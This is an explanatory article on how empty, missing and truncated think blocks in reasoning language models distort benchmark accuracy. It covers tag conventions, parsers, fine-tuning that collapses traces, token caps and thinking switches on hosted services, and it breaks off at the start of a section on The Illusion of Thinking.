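# How empty, missing and truncated think blocks distort the measured accuracy of reasoning language models

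## What is a think block, and how does a model's output become an accuracy figure?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it gives a final answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) explains that "reasoning" here means the model outputs text that works through the task step by step, and does not imply that it reasons as people do. OpenAI's o1 popularized the idea in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a published training recipe, and by mid-2026 such models were a standard part of new releases.

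Many reasoning models separate their working from the answer with a pair of tags, usually `<think>` and `</think>`. The tags and the text between them form the think block, and the text itself is the trace. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, usually grade only what comes after the block. A model can therefore lose marks because of a problem with the block, but it can also leave the block empty without losing any.

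Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think*, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a short sample. The question is whether a dinosaur or a cow named Moo Moo would win a fight. The trace restates the question and goes on, "Hmm, first I need to break this down", the block closes, and the answer awards the fight to the cow. No answer key covers that one, so here is an invented question that a program can grade. A bus carries 48 passengers, 15 get off and 9 get on; how many are on board? With OPEN and CLOSE standing for the two tags, a complete output might be:

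```
OPEN 48 - 15 = 33, and 33 + 9 = 42. CLOSE
The answer is \boxed{42}.
```

The model learns this layout during training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early version, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the tags. No reward depended on the content of the trace. The tags are tokens (word pieces) that the model predicts like any others, and in ordinary generation nothing forces it to produce them.

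### Three ways of marking the block

Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba (anyone can download the parameters), generates both the opening and closing tags itself. The output therefore contains the whole block, and a program can search for its beginning and end.

By contrast, Olmo 3 7B's prompt template, the fixed text that the software wraps around each question, already ends with the opening tag. The model therefore starts writing inside the block, and its output contains the closing tag but not the opening one. Ai2's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, a note on template settings, describes the same setup for the 32B version, and *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) shows a template of this kind as the default for the reasoning models it studies.

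In the third arrangement, the trace arrives in its own field, so the user never sees tags. DeepSeek returns the trace as `reasoning_content`, next to a `content` field with the answer. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, separates the two on the server. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, its trace field was also called `reasoning_content` but is now `reasoning`; the old name still works but may be removed. The raw format behind such a field can vary widely. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser* shows that OpenAI's gpt-oss models use no think tags and write the trace to an "analysis" channel and the answer to a "final" one.

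Services also mix these conventions. When Google Cloud hosts DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on, the `content` field holds the trace, then a closing tag, then the answer, with no opening tag. A program that requires both tags would miss the reasoning, and so would one that reads only a separate reasoning field.

### From one response to a score

A typical run starts by putting the bus question into a prompt template, which adds markers that show the model where the user's text ends and its own begins. The evaluator usually adds an instruction about the form of the answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, the most complete study of these failures so far, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ask for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that makes the answer easy to find.

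The template may also include a setting that turns reasoning off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that setting `enable_thinking` to false in Qwen3 makes the template write an empty think block at the start of the response. The model then answers directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training it on examples in this same format. An empty block is intended in this mode and counts as a format failure only in a run that was supposed to produce reasoning.

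Next the model generates text one token at a time until it emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the token cap. The cap covers the trace and the answer together, as DeepSeek states for its own service. A common cap is 32,768 tokens, which DeepSeek-AI used to evaluate R1 and Ai2 recommends for Olmo 3. Twist and colleagues applied the same limit to the prompt and output combined, so a long question left slightly less room for the output. Outputs can reach caps of this size. *Evaluating the Thinking Efficiency of Models*, a guide for the evaluation tool EvalScope, notes that R1-type models frequently write more than 10,000 tokens. It sets its own cap at 20,000 and advises a high value to avoid truncation.

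The server reports why generation ended. SiliconFlow, a company that hosts models, labels a response `length` when it hits the token limit; a normal ending is typically labeled `stop`. A trace can be cut short in two ways, but the label distinguishes only an overflow, in which the model reaches the limit inside the think block. In an early stop, the model emits its end-of-sequence token before closing the block, and the response gets the same label as a finished one.

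A parser then splits the output into trace and answer. The sample code in Qwen's *Quickstart* searches backwards for the last closing tag and treats everything up to it as trace and everything after it as answer. If it finds no closing tag, it sets the split point to zero, and the entire output becomes the answer. That is reasonable for a chat program, which has to display something. In an evaluation, however, the parser passes a trace that was cut off halfway to the next step as an answer, and the record shows no trace even though the model wrote a long one.

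A parser also has to follow the model's tag convention. Twist and colleagues built a library, ThinkPack, that reads the convention from the model's template or lets the user specify it. If the convention is that the prompt supplies the opening tag, ThinkPack accepts a text with only a closing tag as a complete trace. They checked the parser by hand on 100 outputs covering all of its categories, and it matched the human label every time, but the check covered only the formats in their study.

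The extractor then picks out the answer, here the 42 in the box, and the grader compares it with the answer key. For mathematics, the grader can be a rule or a symbolic algebra program. For code, the grader runs the submitted program against tests. The bus response scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0, and under the usual rules, a response in which the extractor finds no answer also scores 0.

Averaging these marks gives pass@1, the share of all questions answered correctly with one response each. With N questions and a mark cᵢ of 0 or 1 for each,

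pass@1 = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N.

When a model picks its tokens partly at random, one response per question gives a noisy estimate of accuracy, so many evaluators sample several responses and average their scores. DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 responses per question for the AIME competition problems and 16 for the MATH set. The average still estimates how often a single response is right, and it is still called pass@1.

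You can see very little of this process in the published number. EvalScope prints a results table for a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, with the score and the number of questions at each difficulty level. The average score, weighted by the number of questions, is 92.0%. The table doesn't show how many responses hit the 20,000-token cap or how many contained a trace. It is also unclear how many responses were scored. The sample configuration requests one per question, but a score of 0.9587 on 105 questions would mean 100.66 correct answers, which is impossible if each question has one response marked right or wrong.

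### Four states of a response

Twist and colleagues sort every response into one of four states according to what happened to its think block. They consider only the block's structure and do not judge the quality of the reasoning.

A response is valid when its trace is complete, is not empty, and can be separated from the answer:

```
OPEN 48 - 15 = 33, and 33 + 9 = 42. CLOSE
The answer is \boxed{42}.
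```

It is empty when both tags are present with nothing between them:

```
OPEN CLOSE
The answer is \boxed{42}.
```

It is missing when the parser can find no trace:

```
48 - 15 = 33, and 33 + 9 = 42.
The answer is \boxed{42}.
```

And it is truncated when a trace begins but never closes:

```
OPEN 48 - 15 = 33, and 33 + 9 = 42. But wait, does the
driver count as a passenger? Reading the question again,
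```

The missing example contains the same arithmetic as the valid one, but without the tags. "Missing" therefore means only that no trace could be found, whether or not the model did any working. The truncated example reaches 42 but ends before giving it as the final answer. A strict extractor finds no answer in this response, while one that accepts any number in the text might take the 42 or a wrong intermediate figure such as 33.

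These failures have causes in training, templates and the cap, but the score depends only on how often each state occurs and how often the responses in it are right.

### Splitting the score by state

Every response falls into exactly one state, so the correct responses can be counted state by state and added up. Write VR, ER, MR and TR for the shares of responses that are valid, empty, missing and truncated, and a with a subscript for the accuracy inside each group. Then

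pass@1 = VR × a_V + ER × a_E + MR × a_M + TR × a_T, with VR + ER + MR + TR = 1.

This identity is arithmetic and requires no assumptions about how models work. If a state never occurs, its term is zero. With several responses per question, the identity holds over the pooled responses as long as every question gets the same number of responses. The accuracy a_V, which Twist and colleagues call Rpass@1, is useful enough on its own to discuss separately.

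Here are two invented models, each answering 100 questions once.

| State | A: responses | A: accuracy | A: correct | B: responses | B: accuracy | B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 70 | 80% | 56 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Empty | 0 | – | 0 | 80 | 55% | 44 |
| Missing | 10 | 40% | 4 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Truncated | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| All | 100 | 60% | 60 | 100 | 60% | 60 |

For model A the sum is 0.70 × 80% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.20 × 0% = 60%. For model B it is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 55% = 60%. A leaderboard would show a tie, even though A usually writes out its reasoning and sometimes fails to finish, while B leaves its think block empty four times out of five.

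Real models can also have similar accuracy but very different think blocks. Twist and colleagues gave 256 chemistry questions to several small models before doing any training of their own. NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B scored 34.0% and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, scored 32.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the results don't show which model is more accurate. Nemotron's think blocks were valid in 73.0% of responses and truncated in 27.0%. Llama-R1's were valid in 57.4%, missing in 42.6% and never truncated.

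The identity also shows how much each type of response contributed to a model's score. Nemotron's valid responses were right 46.5% of the time, and 0.730 × 46.5% accounts for its whole score, so the truncated quarter of its responses contributed nothing. Llama-R1's valid responses were right 51.7% of the time and contributed 29.7 points. The other 2.7 points must come from the responses with no detectable trace, which were therefore right roughly 6% of the time.

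The states contain different questions, so such gaps can't be attributed to the failure alone. Hard questions may well produce both longer traces and more wrong answers. If all of Nemotron's truncated responses had finished, their accuracy would not necessarily have matched the 46.5% of the valid ones.

Each invented model shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. Model A's 60% may understate what the model can do. Twenty of its responses scored zero because they ended before an answer appeared, and if a higher cap let half of them finish correctly, the score would rise to 70% with no change in the model. Model B's 60% is a fair count of its right answers, but it isn't the score of a model that reasons before answering, because 80 of its 100 responses contained no reasoning. If those direct answers were right 60% of the time instead of 55%, B would score 64% and rank above A despite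 answering most questions without reasoning.

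## Why do think blocks come out empty, missing or cut off?

Some think blocks are empty because someone asked the model not to reason. Qwen3 is a hybrid model whose weights can answer with or without reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* explains that Alibaba's team took a model that already reasoned and fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with traces and examples with empty blocks. They also taught it two flags, `/think` and `/no_think`, which a user can type into a message. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, only the flagship models went through this stage, and the smaller ones learned both modes from the flagships.

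An evaluator who leaves `/no_think` in a shared prompt will get empty think blocks from a model that is working as designed. The model writes the empty block itself, so both tags appear in its output. If the evaluator instead sets `enable_thinking` to false, the template puts the empty block in the prompt, and the model's output starts with the answer. A parser that reads only the output finds no tags and reports a missing block.

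The model can also skip its reasoning when thinking is turned on. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows that the template inserts nothing in this case, whereas the template for QwQ, another Alibaba reasoning model, always supplies the opening think tag.

R1 has no such switch, but it can skip its reasoning too. In a usage note, DeepSeek warns that R1-series models tend to write an opening tag, a blank line and a closing tag in response to certain queries, and that this can hurt their performance. The note doesn't give the frequency of the problem or the kind of query that triggers it. DeepSeek recommends making every response start with the opening tag and a line break. This ensures that a block begins, but the model could still close it immediately.

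Researchers sometimes skip the reasoning on purpose. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this with a think block that contains only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." A parser would count that trace as valid because the block is complete and contains text. Inserting an empty block by hand can also differ from using a model's official setting for turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, compares the two methods. For the Qwen3.5 models, both produce the same prompt. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the prompts differ by a flag or a line about reasoning effort, and these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the inserted block than with the official setting.

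### Fine-tuning on answers without traces

A model can also lose its think blocks by accident, when someone fine-tunes it for a new task on data that has questions and answers but no reasoning traces. To measure this, Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B), each on 2,674 chemistry questions. Every target response had an explanation followed by the final answer, with no think tags.

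The researchers trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They made three passes through the data and used two random seeds for each setting. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 256 held-out chemistry questions, 256 grade-school math problems from GSM8K and 256 Python tasks from EvalPlus. The model answered each question once, always picking the most probable next token, which removed randomness from sampling.

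A dataset without traces still has to be put into the model's format somehow, and there are two obvious ways to do it. One is to place an empty think block before each response, and the other is to leave the block out altogether. Applied to the bus question from earlier, the targets would be:

```
Empty block:  OPEN CLOSE 48 - 15 = 33, and 33 + 9 = 42. The answer is 42.
No block:     48 - 15 = 33, and 33 + 9 = 42. The answer is 42.
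```

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that each token of the target becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. For a question x and a target with tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimizes

loss = −[m₁ log p(y₁ | x) + m₂ log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + m_T log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)],

where m is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a token that the trainer masks. Normally every target token counts. Suppose a reasoning model starts out with a 2% chance of closing its block right after opening it. In the empty-block format, the closing tag then adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the chance rises to 98%, the tag adds only 0.02, so training pushes hard in that direction. In the no-block format, the first target token is the first word of the explanation, and training makes it less likely that the model opens a block at all. Neither format contains a single token that rewards writing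 a trace.

The chemistry results fit this account closely. When Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B trained without a block, all their chemistry responses ended up with missing blocks, and when they trained with an empty block, all their blocks came out empty. Under the empty-block format, only about 10% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry responses still had a valid trace after 400 steps, and none did by step 700 with either seed, even though its chemistry accuracy rose during training.

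The table shows the percentage of responses with a valid trace before and after training. An asterisk marks each model's default format. The final percentages have margins of error of up to seven points either way.

| Model | Chemistry: before | Chemistry: no block | Chemistry: empty block | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: no block | GSM8K: empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0* | 98.4 | 96.3 | 60.2* |
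| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 | 59.2* | 61.5 | 99.6 | 44.9* | 79.7 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 | 0.2* | 70.9 | 93.8 | 58.6* | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 | 0.0* | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.4* | 99.8 |

On GSM8K, a model's own default was the worse choice for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B, and it made no real difference for Nemotron-7B. Llama-R1-8B produced more valid traces after empty-block training than before it. Before that training, its most common failure was leaving out the tags. Every empty-block example contains a pair of tags, so the training may have taught the model to use them again. Twist and colleagues did not test that explanation.

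The damage also occurs in larger models and in subjects other than chemistry. Qwen3-14B lost its chemistry traces in the same way. Training Qwen3-8B on math or code with empty blocks also caused a collapse, often worst in the subject of the training data. Higher learning rates brought it on faster. Each of these checks used a single seed.

### Masking, and traces from a teacher

If the loss rewards an empty block, the simple fix is to exclude the block from the loss. Twist and colleagues kept the empty tags in the training text but set m to zero for them. The model then learns to produce the chemistry answer after an empty block, but is not trained to produce the empty block itself. In a variant, they also masked the question, so only the response counted.

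Masking worked well for Qwen3-8B. At the end of training, 81.4% of its chemistry responses had a valid trace with the block masked and 83.0% with the question masked too, compared with 0% without masking. Nemotron-7B reached 75.4% and 82.0%. Most of the remaining failures in these two models were truncated blocks, which both had also produced before any fine-tuning.

The case for masking is weaker with the other two models. Llama-R1-8B finished with 61.7% and 53.7% valid chemistry traces, far better than with its default format but below the 70.9% it got from training on unmasked empty blocks. On GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B kept 69.3% and 52.5%, again below the 79.7% from unmasked empty blocks. Masking removes the direct reward for an empty block, but the answer tokens still change weights that the model also uses to write and close traces.

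Another remedy is to supply the missing traces. Twist and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked it to summarize briefly the steps between them. After two attempts they had usable traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples and left the rest without one. Qwen3-8B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B were then trained on this data, a form of distillation, and at least 97.9% of each model's chemistry traces were valid.

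After this fine-tuning, only 23.6% of Olmo-3-7B's chemistry responses and 21.9% of its GSM8K responses had a valid trace, the worst result of any method for this model. Nearly all the rest were truncated, even though the teacher's traces in the training data all had closing tags. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with this kind of fine-tuning, but they have no direct evidence for it.

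### Overflow and early stop

Olmo's truncated blocks turn out to have two quite different causes. Twist and colleagues counted the overflows, which hit the token limit, separately from the early stops. These are the figures for one seed, as percentages of all responses:

| Training | Test | Truncated | Overflow | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | Chemistry | 41.8 | 39.8 | 2.0 |
| No block | GSM8K | 55.1 | 0.4 | 54.7 |
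| Empty block | Chemistry | 39.1 | 37.1 | 2.0 |
| Empty block | GSM8K | 19.9 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| Distillation | Chemistry | 77.7 | 12.1 | 65.6 |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 78.9 | 0.0 | 78.9 |

After no-block training, 141 GSM8K responses were truncated, but only one of the 256 responses (0.4%) hit the token cap. A higher cap could have helped at most that one, because the model had already stopped in the other 140. On chemistry, 102 of the 107 truncated responses hit the cap, and some of those might have finished with a higher cap.

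The early stops may be related to Olmo's template, which supplies the opening tag. A model that has learned to write an explanation and an answer and then stop would do all of that at test time inside a block it never closes. This could explain the no-block result on GSM8K. It can't fully explain the early stops, though, because distillation taught the model to close its blocks and produced even more early stops.

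Preventing a reasoning model from stopping early did not fully restore its accuracy in one test, which suggests that early stopping is more than a bad habit. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had trained on repeated solutions and then gone through further instruction training, after which it closed its think block in only 26% of answers. When the experimenters made the tokens that end a response almost impossible to pick until the block was closed, the figure rose to 91%, but the model regained only 43% of the accuracy it had lost in the further training. In another condition, the same restriction made the model write until the token limit in 97% of samples and close its block in just 3%. A few more steps of reasoning training worked much better than the restriction.

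Overflow can come from a model stuck in a loop as well as from a hard question that needs a long trace. In a loop, raising the cap mostly produces more repetition. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports a small share of unclosed blocks at a cap of 4,096 tokens and attributes most of them to repetition. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more persistent case in the thinking variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which on some prompts never closed the block and kept reasoning indefinitely. With no cap on generation, they scored near zero. The report tentatively attributes this to too little reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs, since larger models in the same families stop much more reliably.

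The Mellum2 team dealt with it by setting a reasoning budget in vLLM, which forces the model out of the block after 32,000 tokens. But the software doesn't always apply the budget. A user on vLLM's discussion forum reported trying to extract data from document images with Qwen3.5-9B. On dense pages, the model used up all its output tokens inside the block and never returned the data. The user set a budget, but vLLM 0.18.0 ignored it without raising an error.

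### Thinking switches on hosted services

Settings can also fail on hosted services, where the evaluator can't inspect the template. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tested official model services with a multiplication problem. The service for Anthropic's Claude Opus accepted a request to disable thinking but still returned a thinking block and reported 182 thinking tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected a request for no reasoning with an error. The error is better for evaluators because they at least find out that the setting didn't work. An evaluator who trusted the Opus setting would have recorded a score obtained with thinking as "no thinking".

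The opposite mistake is to leave out the thinking setting and assume that thinking is then off. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) documents an endpoint that reasoned when the request didn't mention thinking and returned an error when the request asked to disable it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a vendor whose service turns thinking on when the thinking field is missing. Settings also change while a study is running. Google replaced Gemini's numeric thinking budget with named levels, and as *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) notes, a request that sends only the old budget gets the default level with no error. Each results file from that study lists any setting the software had to drop, which seems a sensible precaution.

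Token counts can help catch an ignored switch, but they aren't always reliable. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 892 replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash to arithmetic questions ended at the length limit, although the reported counts for some were as low as three output tokens. Hidden reasoning may have used up the rest of the limit.

An evaluator who controls the server can turn thinking off more dependably. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes a template that closes the think block immediately and a ban on the opening tag so that the model can't start another.

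Even when the switch works, a reasoning model may be too expensive to test properly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tried to run three reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, through hosted services that charge by the token. QwQ-32B wasn't available from the provider. MiniMax-M2.7, capped at 16,384 tokens, gave a usable answer in only 64.6% of responses.

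Qwen3.5-9B gave no answers at caps of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Every response ran to the cap, and at 4,096 the answer field received 38 characters. At 8,192 tokens the model answered 59.4% of the time. The probes used only four questions at the lowest cap and eight at each of the others, so the percentages are rough, but the complete failure at the two lower caps is hard to attribute to chance. Qwen recommends 32,768 tokens for this model.

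Bahuguna sees this as a limit of paying by the token on a small budget, since all three models are free to download and someone with their own hardware could generate the longer outputs. The provider's thinking switch did work for Qwen3.5-9B, but Bahuguna didn't count the result as a test of a reasoning model, because with its reasoning off it is an ordinary model.

### Reasoning that ends up outside the block

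Turning thinking off doesn't necessarily stop a model from working through the problem. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text six models wrote before their final answers contained any actual inference. The judge agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the five models whose thinking could be switched off completely, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of open-ended responses that did so from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

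*Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) found that several recent "instruct" models, which are sold without a think block, also write thousands of tokens of attempts and second thoughts on competition math problems. So a missing or empty block is weak evidence that the model answered directly.

Software can also close the block while the model carries on reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied two methods that save tokens by inserting a closing tag once the model seems to have settled on an answer. In some responses the model kept reasoning in the answer section and later wrote its own closing tag. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 34% and 23% of QwQ-32B's responses under the two methods, and in 16% and 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The rates for Qwen3-14B and a much smaller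 R1 distillation stayed below 3%.

Koh and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter R1 model on math problems and never saw a second closing tag when the model had closed the think block itself. When an inserted tag had cut off more than 90% of the reasoning, the model wrote a second one around 40% of the time. Second tags also appeared when the software inserted the first because a thinking budget had run out, so a budget like the one in vLLM may not end the block cleanly either.

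The extra text can be long. Under one of the methods, this model's affected responses to AIME competition problems had a median of 4,674 tokens before the second closing tag and 463 after it. A parser that splits the output at the first closing tag would treat everything after that tag as the answer.

Koh and colleagues also found that they could mostly suppress the behavior by increasing the model's attention to the inserted tag. This largely preserved overall accuracy, but among the 99 affected responses on the MATH benchmark, accuracy dropped from 91.9% to 79.8%, and among the 44 on GSM8K, from 84.1% to 68.2%. In at least some of those cases, the model seems to have needed the reasoning that the inserted tag was meant to cut off.

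## How far can cut-off reasoning lower a score?

A low enough token cap can bring almost any model's accuracy close to zero. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured the whole range for Qwen3-8B by running it on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions seven times, changing only the cap.

| Token cap | Accuracy (%) | Responses that hit the cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
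| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

The lowest score equals one right answer. Nearly all of the rise in accuracy came between 128 and 512 tokens, as most responses began to fit within the cap. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished but 51.55% were right, so more than 10 points must have come from responses that the cap cut off. Those responses already contained the right number when generation stopped.

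The responses in this sweep seem to have had no think blocks, so the sweep shows how a cap affects ordinary worked solutions. The same caps lower a reasoning model's score more. In a separate run with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, the same model used all of them on reasoning in every response and scored 8.4%.

Verma also found truncation by accident, while studying whether asking for JSON, a structured data format, lowers accuracy. In the baseline without JSON, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on 200 GSM8K questions. It normally scores about 92% on GSM8K, so Verma treated the result as impossible and looked for a fault. Thinking was still on, and the traces hit the token limit before any answer appeared.

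The baseline scored 27.2%, about 65 points too low, though the book calls this a false 27-point format effect. With thinking off, the baseline rose to 90.9%. Asking for JSON gave 95.1%, and forcing the output to follow a JSON grammar gave 93.9%. The error was easy to spot because the model's usual score was well known. With a new model or a private benchmark, 27.2% might have passed as a real result.

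### Splitting the score into finished and unfinished responses

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen models with thinking on and off under the same caps. They described the loss with a formula that needs only two groups of responses.

As in the split by think-block state, each group contributes its share of the responses times its accuracy. With F for the share that finish under the cap, a_F for the accuracy of those, and a_U for the accuracy of the unfinished ones,

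accuracy = F × a_F + (1 − F) × a_U.

With thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses finished. Those were right 99.0% of the time and the unfinished ones 31.8% of the time:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%.

That necessarily equals the score Nie and colleagues observed, because the inputs come from the same responses as the total. The formula is useful for locating the loss. With thinking off, the model scored 93.1% under the same cap and used 152 tokens on average. With thinking on, the responses that finished reasoning were even more accurate, so the whole 36.2-point deficit relative to thinking off comes from the responses that hit the cap.

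The scoring behind the 31.8% was lenient towards unfinished responses, because the extractor took the last number in the text when it found no marked answer. Without fallbacks like this, the total would have been below 6%, so the fallbacks also supplied most of the answers in the finished responses.

The table gives the main comparisons. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and BBH here means five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as working out dates and tracking shuffled objects.

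| Model | Test | Token cap | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 256 | 87.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 512 | 93.1 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | 512 | 93.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GSM8K | 512 | 95.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GSM8K | 4,096 | 98.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | BBH | 1,024 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
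| Qwen3-8B | BBH | 2,048 | 75.1 | 86.0 |

On MATH-500, thinking scored 13.6 points lower than non-thinking at 2,048 tokens and 2.4 points higher at 4,096. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the small lead could be chance. The deficit at 2,048 tokens is more reliable. It also appeared in a second pair of runs on different hardware, which scored 44.0% with thinking and 64.4% without, although that thinking score was more than 10 points lower than the one in the table.

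### The cap at which thinking overtakes not thinking

Let d be the accuracy with thinking off. The two modes tie when

F × a_F + (1 − F) × a_U = d.

Collecting the terms with F gives F × (a_F − a_U) = d − a_U, and so

F = (d − a_U) / (a_F − a_U).

This expression gives the share of responses that must finish for thinking to catch up in accuracy. The crossover cap is the token limit at which that share finishes. If unfinished responses are almost never right, the expression simplifies to d / a_F.

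On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scores 93.1% with thinking off. If 99.0% of its finished thinking responses are correct and all unfinished ones are wrong, 94% of responses must finish for thinking to match that score (93.1 / 99.0). If 31.8% of the unfinished responses are correct, 91% must finish. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, about 93% finished, and the model also scored 93.1% with thinking on, but it used 744 tokens per response, compared with 153 with thinking off.

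A typical trace length is therefore a poor guide to the cap. Half of this model's responses finished within about 540 tokens, but the crossover came at nearly four times that length because it depends on the longest tenth of responses. If a model is more accurate with thinking off than when it finishes reasoning, the required share exceeds 100% and no cap is high enough to produce a crossover.

Nie and colleagues report that the loss grows with model size. With a 512-token cap, thinking lowered accuracy by 36.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 77.7 for Qwen3.5-9B and 77.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. In the formula, F accounts for the difference. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's responses finished within the cap, compared with 37.4% for the 8B model, so nearly all of the 27B model's scored responses were unfinished. The 27B model was also more accurate with thinking off, so about 96.5% of its responses must finish for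 thinking to match that accuracy. At 4,096 tokens, its accuracy was still 10.5 points lower with thinking on than with it off.

The longer traces account for the loss, but they may not be due to model size. The 9B model is barely larger than the 8B one, yet its median response was 993 tokens, compared with 540. It also belongs to a later generation, Qwen3.5. In a supplementary test, Qwen3-32B, which is from the same generation as Qwen3-8B but four times its size, lost 38.3 points at 512 tokens, almost the same as the 8B model. The test had only 120 questions, but it suggests that generation mattered more than size.

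### Why the finished responses look so good

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, about 93% of Qwen3-8B's responses finished, and its total score was 93.1%. The 99.0% shouldn't be taken as the score the model would get if every response could finish.

Only short responses finish under a tight token cap, and short traces tend to go with easy questions. With thinking on and a 2,048-token cap, Qwen3-8B solved 81.4% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 21.6% of the hardest. As the cap rises, responses to harder questions also finish, which can lower the accuracy of finished responses. At 1,024 tokens, the accuracy of finished MATH-500 responses was 100%, but only one response had finished. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% of responses finished, and 78.7% of those were correct.

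The accuracy of unfinished responses also changed between the same two caps, rising from 17.8% to 36.5%, because longer fragments more often contain the right number. A forecast that holds both accuracies fixed can therefore be inaccurate. Nie and colleagues were off by about 12 points when they projected MATH-500 results from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. They were off by only 0.8 points when they projected BBH results from 512 to 2,048 tokens, where the accuracy of unfinished responses had barely changed.

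### Is a fixed cap a fair test?

Arguably, none of this is a measurement error, because users face caps too: tokens cost money and take time to generate. If a service allows 512 tokens, its users will get 56.9% accuracy with thinking on and 93.1% with it off, and a benchmark that gave the model unlimited room would mislead them. Nie and colleagues take roughly this view, asking which mode to use under the cap a service actually applies.

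A score measured under a token cap can be very useful, but it describes the model and the cap together. On BBH, Qwen3-8B scored 1.5 points lower with thinking on than with it off at a cap of 1,024 tokens, but 10.9 points higher at 2,048. Whether thinking helps on these tasks therefore depends on the cap, and users can't apply a leaderboard result that doesn't state it.

Many evaluations cap output at limits that users wouldn't face. These caps may be software defaults or a way to save money on a test run. A user who sees a response break off can raise the limit or turn thinking off, but a benchmark gives the response a zero, the same as a wrong answer.

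Accuracy under a stated cap is therefore a separate quantity from ability given room to finish. Ability is the level at which the score stops rising as the cap goes up, with almost no responses still hitting the cap. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking off, ability is about 93%, and the scores in Verma's sweep, from 0.08% upwards, are all correct measurements of accuracy at their own caps.

If a model's responses keep hitting the cap however high it is set, as happens when the model is stuck in a loop, those unfinished responses should count against the model, because failing to stop is part of its behavior.

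### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument over whether low scores reflect token caps or limited ability began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Around the same size, the traces became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

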